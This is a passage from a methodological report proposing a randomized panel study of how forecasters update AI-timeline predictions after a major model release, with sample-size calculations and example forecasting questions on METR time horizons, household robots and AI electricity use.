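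Choosing which events to study creates a similar bias. A sensible forecaster moves her date earlier when a strong model appears and slightly later when a month passes without one. For example, each month might have a 25% chance of a strong release. If a release moves her expected date six months earlier and a month without one moves it two months later, her average change is zero, as it should be. A researcher who looked only at the months with releases would see her date move earlier every time and might conclude that she always overreacts.

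Newspapers can also misreport how far a forecast moved. Longterm Wiki, summarising a clarification by the AI Futures Project, reports that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* compared the group's old most likely dates with its new medians, which exaggerated the change. The most likely year is often earlier than the median, because AI could arrive much later than expected but no earlier than the present. If a forecaster's most likely year is 2027 and her median moves from 2029 to 2030, her median has changed by one year, but a newspaper that compares 2027 with 2030 will report a change of three years.

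The reaction to METR's estimate shows how hard it is to judge from the outside whether a group has overreacted. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were going too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly less than 50%. He also thought that many people were making up for not updating earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. If someone had both updated late and gone too far, comparing their revision only with METR's evidence would overstate how much they had overreacted.

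Publishing forecasts on a fixed schedule reduces this selection effect, because readers also hear about the quarters in which little changed. The AI Futures Project said in April it tentatively planned to publish every quarter, and its August post reported only a slight change. But the group published the November revision between regular updates, as the "3.5" in the title indicates, because it considered the news urgent.

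## A study plan for the next AI model release

A panel could combine these methods in a single study of the next major model release. The plan below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented except where it names a source.

1. The organisers publish a time-stamped plan that fixes the event, the questions and the analysis.
2. Every four weeks, all members forecast the affected and unaffected questions. They also say how likely a major release is before the next survey, and what they would forecast after a weak, a strong and an astonishing one.
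3. Three to seven days after the release, all members forecast again without seeing anyone else's answers. They then say what they have read, whose forecasts they have seen, and what they expect the panel's average to be.
4. On day 8, the organisers randomly divide everyone who answered into a visible arm and a hidden arm. Both arms can revise their forecasts on days 8, 11 and 14, but only the visible arm sees its own current average and how far that average has moved since before the release.
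5. Six months later, both arms forecast the same questions again.

Because members are randomly assigned to arms on day 8, people who drop out earlier can't make the arms differ. As a check, the arms' answers from step 3 should match, apart from chance. Members of the hidden arm get the same opportunities to revise because people can change their forecasts on second thought, without any influence from others. However, someone who has just written 30% may be reluctant to change it, so the study may understate how much members follow one another.

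The visible arm needs several visits so its members have time to respond to one another. In the earlier example, three visits would bring its difference-in-differences to 0.75, close to the eventual 0.8. The display should show the average log-odds converted back to a probability, so that members who move partway toward it don't shift the arm's average.

The question about the panel's average helps show whether members of the hidden arm are following a consensus they only imagine. The evidence is weak, though, because a member who has changed her mind may assume that others have too. Organisers should ask each member this question after she has given her own forecast, and shouldn't reward her for getting it right.

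The plan should name the triple difference on day 14 as its one main result. If the tests were independent, testing five results at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The plan should also include the raters' relevance scores, the clustering by question and the replacement values for forecasts of 0% and 100%.

### Choosing the release

Organisers seldom know a release date far ahead, so they always need a recent set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already answers roughly monthly, but its surveys stay open for about three weeks. One ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next, from 19 May to 10 June. A survey was open on 45 of those 52 days, so a release on a random day would probably have fallen during one. Opening the survey for only five days every four weeks would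 make this much less likely.

The event could be the next flagship model release from any of five named companies. That rule would have missed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of more urgent warnings. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so panel members could still rely on METR's judgement even if organisers hid the panel's consensus. Organisers could include such reports and analyse them separately from releases.

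The same report was news to some forecasters and not to others. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that it changed his views only slightly, and notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If members had said in advance what they expected METR to find, researchers could compare those who expected 1.2 times with those who expected 2 times. If both groups changed their forecasts by the same amount after reading "about 2", something other than the size of the estimate probably caused the change.

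### A question about software tasks

The affected questions could include this one:

*By 31 December 2027, will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least T hours for any AI model, using the task suite named in the study plan?*

The organisers would use a pilot survey to set T so that the typical forecast is about 30%. The question has to name the task suite because changing the tasks can change a model's score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If METR stops using the named suite, the organisers should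 drop the question from the scoring but keep the forecasts, since the study needs only the changes in forecasts.

T must also lie within the range the suite can measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, values above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite METR was using in May 2026. Measuring a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, so members would usually not have METR's result when they answer in the first week. METR also skips some releases or measures them late. A forecast of 40% might therefore combine an 80% chance that METR measures a strong enough candidate in time with a 50% chance that it passes. A release could raise the first probability without changing the member's view of AI, so the organisers should ask for both probabilities.

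The 80% horizon can also fall when a model improves on tasks it usually fails, because METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each model's successes and failures (METR, 2026).

Some organisers may prefer to ask for a number of hours and count how many times the forecast doubles, but doublings aren't always equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so counting doublings is less misleading for tasks of several hours.

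A single benchmark can't represent AI capability in general. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A second affected question could be about those internal tasks, if OpenAI is likely to keep publishing the data.

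A third question could be whether METR's staff will judge any evaluation designed by an AI system to be useful. Newsroom America reports that none passed in November. Better coding is only weak evidence of the judgement needed to design a useful evaluation, so raters would probably give this question a low relevance score. If forecasts for it rose as much as those for the time horizon, members might be excited about AI in general, or they might believe that progress in coding carries over to judgement.

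### Robots and electricity

A household-robot question could serve as a weakly affected one:

*By 31 December 2027, will an independent test show a household robot on general sale clearing a table and loading a dishwasher in at least 90% of attempts, in ten homes it has never seen before?*

The test has to be independent because a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment (Rivière and Denain, *Where Autonomy Works*, 2026).

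Robotics is less separate from other AI than it may seem. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, their forecast had risen to 74%, an increase of 1.25 in log-odds. The reasons listed there include research labs' progress on learning from video. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports a similar surprise. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges, such as using a key to open a door, and expected them to take years, but a company completed 11 within months. Robot news of this size could easily obscure the general shift that the organisers want to measure, and faster AI research might also speed up robotics.

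Electricity use seems safer, at least in the near future:

*Will AI use at least X% of US electricity in 2027?*

The median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues expected this share to rise from about 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. Better models could attract more customers and lead companies to build more data centres, or they could do the same work with less computing power. Either way, electricity use in 2027 depends mostly on data centres that already exist or are under construction.

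Members can help estimate how much a general speed-up in AI progress would change the forecast on each question. Before the release, the organisers ask members what they would forecast both if AI progress doubled in speed and if it didn't. The table shows the effect of a release that raises one member's probability of a doubling from 20% to 35%.

| Question | If progress doubles in speed | If it doesn't | Forecast before | Forecast after | Change in log-odds |
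|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 2027 | 80% | 20% | 32% | 41% | 0.39 |
| Household robot, 2027 | 50% | 25% | 30% | 34% | 0.17 |
| Electricity, 2030 | 60% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 0.23 |
| Electricity, 2027 | 32% | 30% | 30.4% | 30.7% | 0.01 |

With these numbers, the robot question would move more than two fifths as far as the software question, even for a member in an ordinary mood. The 2030 electricity question would move even further, but the 2027 version would hardly move. Real releases also provide direct evidence about software, so the robot question would move less relative to the software question. Organisers could use such answers to replace a question before the study starts, or to check the raters' relevance scores.

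The study needs more questions than these, perhaps ten of each kind. But experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on surveys of five or six questions, for which they also wrote explanations. At that rate, twenty questions would take nearly three hours. The organisers could drop the written explanations and randomly assign each member four questions of each kind, which that member would answer in every survey.

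Organisers should also keep the background information the same in every survey. Murphy and colleagues told members that generative AI already assisted 2% of work hours, but a later version of the source implied about 4%. If organisers correct such a figure between two surveys, forecasts may rise even if nobody's view of the future has changed.

### Interpreting the results

| Result | Explanations it favours | What it leaves open |
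|---|---|---|
| Both sets of questions rise by similar amounts | A better mood, or other news that affects everything | The release may be evidence on both sets, and members may have amplified a small shift |
| Only the affected questions rise, equally in both arms | Members responded to the release itself | The response may be justified or an overreaction, and opinions from outside the panel may have influenced both arms |
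| The affected questions rise more in the visible arm | Members responded to the consensus | They may have learned or herded, or the display may have prompted them to read more about the release |
| The averages match, but the visible arm disagrees less | Members compromised with the consensus | They may have learned or herded |
| Forecasts rise, then fall back within six months | Members overreacted at first | Later bad news, a passing mood or the approach of the deadline may explain the fall |
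| Nothing moves | Members expected the release or thought it uninformative | They may not have been paying attention, or opposing influences may have cancelled out |

Several of these results can occur together. For example, the difference-in-differences might be 0.75 in the visible arm and 0.4 in the hidden arm on day 14. If both were 0.4 six months later, the extra movement in the visible arm would have disappeared while the response to the release remained. That would suggest herding more than learning, since useful information from colleagues should have kept the two arms different unless forecasters in the hidden arm had found it too.

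If both arms were instead at 0.1 six months later, overreaction would be more likely. The evidence for it would be stronger if members had said before the release that such a model should move them by only 0.1, and if nothing discouraging had happened since. If they had predicted a move of 0.4, later news would better explain the fall.

### How many people the study needs

Researchers can calculate the difference-in-differences separately for each member. The number of people needed in each arm is then

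n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (triple difference)²

SD is the standard deviation of these individual results. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. To detect a triple difference of 0.4 when SD is 1, the study needs 2 × 7.85 / 0.16, or about 98 people per arm.

| Triple difference to detect | SD of 0.7 | SD of 1 | SD of 1.5 |
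|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 192 | 392 | 883 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 98 | 221 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 25 | 55 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Stopping on day 14 also requires more people, because the triple difference in the earlier example has reached only 0.35 by then, which takes 128 people per arm to detect.

The standard deviation of 1 is a plausible guess. With one question of each kind and noise of 0.6 in each change, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.85, and real differences between members could account for the rest. Asking each member more questions would reduce the noise. The monthly surveys before the release would give the organisers a better estimate of the noise, but not of how much members differ in their response to a release.

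### Why several releases help more

The calculation above applies only to these questions and this release. Members may follow one another more when a release is confusing or a benchmark is unfamiliar. With only one affected question, researchers couldn't tell whether they had measured a general habit or something peculiar to that question.

Adding people doesn't solve this problem. Assume that the true triple difference varies between releases with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that members' individual noise is independent from one release to the next. If v is that standard deviation and n the number of people per arm, then

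standard error = √((2 × SD² / n + v²) / number of releases)

| Releases | People per arm at each release | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 392 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.12 |

Quadrupling the panel reduces the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.21, while spreading roughly the original number of answers over four releases reduces it to 0.17. An average triple difference of 0.4 would be 1.6 standard errors from zero after one release with 98 people per arm, and more than three after four such releases.

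Repeating the study also helps because some releases will disappoint people. After one successful model, a panel that overreacts to excitement might look like one that became more optimistic over the year. The two might be easier to tell apart after a mix of successes and failures. The organisers should randomly reassign members to arms each time and check whether those who saw the consensus last time behave differently.

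### Practical obstacles

Experts are hard to recruit. Murphy and colleagues listed 4,013 experts, of whom 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. More people joined through other routes, but recruiting a new panel might still mean approaching thousands. Running the study within an existing panel would be easier. If the 264 experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute matched across two surveys were split equally, the study could detect a triple difference of about 0.34, again with a standard deviation of 1.

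With a smaller panel, researchers could show each member the consensus on a random half of her questions and hide it on the rest. Because each member would answer under both conditions, detecting a difference of 0.4 would take about 98 people instead of 196, if the noise on the two halves is independent and has a standard deviation of 1 on each. This design is weaker in one respect, because someone who learns the consensus on one AI question can guess a good deal about the others.

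The organisers must recruit extra people to allow for dropout. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by 4%. With the same losses, the organisers would need to recruit about 133 people for every 98 they want to keep. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, so 266 experts would cost about $530,000 a year.

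The main analysis should exclude employees of the company releasing the model, because they may have known about it in advance or may be too busy with the launch to answer.

Members of the two arms will also talk to each other. Mother Jones describes the people who most fear existential risks from AI as a small world, and two of the three alarmed forecasters it quotes are married to each other. Among the 119 policy experts in the institute's panel, 75 worked at just 17 organisations. Organisers could put everyone from an organisation in the same arm. If colleagues' answers have a correlation of 0.1 and there are four or five members from each organisation, this would raise the number of people needed per arm from 98 to about 131. Ignoring the problem could require even more people, since contact that halves the triple difference from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the number to 392 per arm.

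The organisers would also have to withhold the averages for the study's questions until the last survey closed, because publishing them would show the consensus to the hidden arm.

Releases may come too close together to study separately. In the six months to 8 May 2026, METR added ten models to its chart and listed three more recent ones that it hadn't measured. If major releases arrived at random at a rate of ten every six months, the chance of another one within 14 days would be about 54%. The organisers could include fewer companies, or they could treat two releases within 14 days as one event and still estimate κ.

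Other events will affect the six-month survey most, because by then members will have seen many more models. Fewer events would affect an extra survey after six weeks, but an overreaction would have less time to fade.
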